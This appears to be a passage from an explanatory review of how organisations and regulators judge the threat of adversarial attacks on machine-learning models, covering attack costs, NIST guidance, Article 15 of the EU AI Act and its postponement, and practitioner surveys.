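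A worst-case judgement assumes an attacker with full access and ample computation, so it shouldn't change when attacks become cheaper. Recent history shows why someone might prefer to judge that way. Between 2018 and 2023, the number of queries needed for a targeted label-only attack on an ImageNet classifier fell roughly a hundredfold, allowing for some differences between the tests. A company that felt safe in 2018 because of the query fees, and still used the same system five years later, would have been relying on a badly outdated estimate.

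Worst-case analysis doesn't account for how likely each company is to be attacked. A bank and a podcast distributor may run equally vulnerable models, but only the bank has many people trying to rob it. The approach of Raff and colleagues is therefore more useful for deciding where to spend money, but it doesn't replace testing a model against the strongest available attack to find out whether the model can withstand it.

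The two positions are also closer than they look. Raff and colleagues expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in. This could happen even if the attacks themselves get no easier, because passwords, networks and payment systems would be harder to break. They recommend robust models sooner for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, where a successful attack could gain the attacker a great deal or do great damage.

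Such comparisons are hard to make from published research. Of the 88 security papers from 2019 to 2021 that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 27% did not mention cost. The other 73% did not necessarily estimate what an attacker would pay, because even a remark about computing time counted as a mention.

### Guidance in the United States and law in Europe

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes its taxonomy of attacks as voluntary guidance. In the current edition, Vassilev and colleagues (2025) describe black-box attacks as the most practical kind, because the attacker needs only the interface that ordinary users have. They also note that recent methods can usually evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. Official publications rarely tie practicality to a measured number of queries in this way. But the taxonomy doesn't include an estimate of how many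 attackers will use these methods.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifetime, and to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. High-risk systems include certain systems used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. "Where appropriate", providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including poisoning, attacks on confidentiality and adversarial examples, which the Act defines as inputs designed to make a model err.

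Article 15 requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, so it doesn't demand adversarial training in every case. A provider could try to comply through limits on queries, human review or other controls of the kind that Raff and colleagues recommend. The article sets no perturbation budget, number of queries or minimum accuracy under attack. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use and the harm it could do, not on what an attack would cost.

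Providers don't have to comply yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies need were late, not because it judged attacks to be less of a threat.

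### Cheaper attacks, wider deployment or larger gains

The evidence that judgements of the threat have changed is weak. Apruzzese and colleagues were surprised that practitioners' views had barely moved between 2020 and 2022. The later surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't show a trend either.

The evidence that easier attacks have raised concern comes from the NIST remark about queries and from the handful of practitioners who called evasion easy. The 2023 survey suggests that easier attacks could have put more systems within attackers' reach, but it didn't include a question about whether this had made anyone more worried.

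The evidence for wider deployment is somewhat better. In the 2022 survey, organisations further along in deploying models had more protective measures in place, as did those that had experienced an incident or expected one. These measures included documentation and incident response plans, which a company might adopt for reasons unrelated to adversarial examples. The survey also compared organisations at a single point in time, so it can't show that any of them became more careful as they deployed more models.

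How a company deploys AI can also affect how hard the system is to attack. In the 2023 survey, 48.1% of practitioners said they took someone else's model and trained it further on their own data. An attacker who can download the same original model has a good, free substitute for the company's version, as the attacks on speech recognisers and shopping agents showed. Reusing existing models therefore partly explains both wider deployment and easier attacks.

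The best explanation for why some organisations worry more than others is that attackers have more to gain from them and they have more to lose. In the interviews by Mink and colleagues, the one person who described adversarial attacks as a constant concern worked for a defence contractor. He said his team saw them all the time, while engineers elsewhere tended to regard them as a "boogeyman". In the 2022 survey, people at IT security companies rated evasion as significantly more relevant than other participants did. Attackers have an obvious reason to evade models used in defence and IT security.

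That is still a difference between organisations rather than a change over time. The shopping agents attacked in the 2026 experiments could give ordinary sellers a similar motive, but the large surveys ended in 2023, before companies had much reason to consider that possibility.
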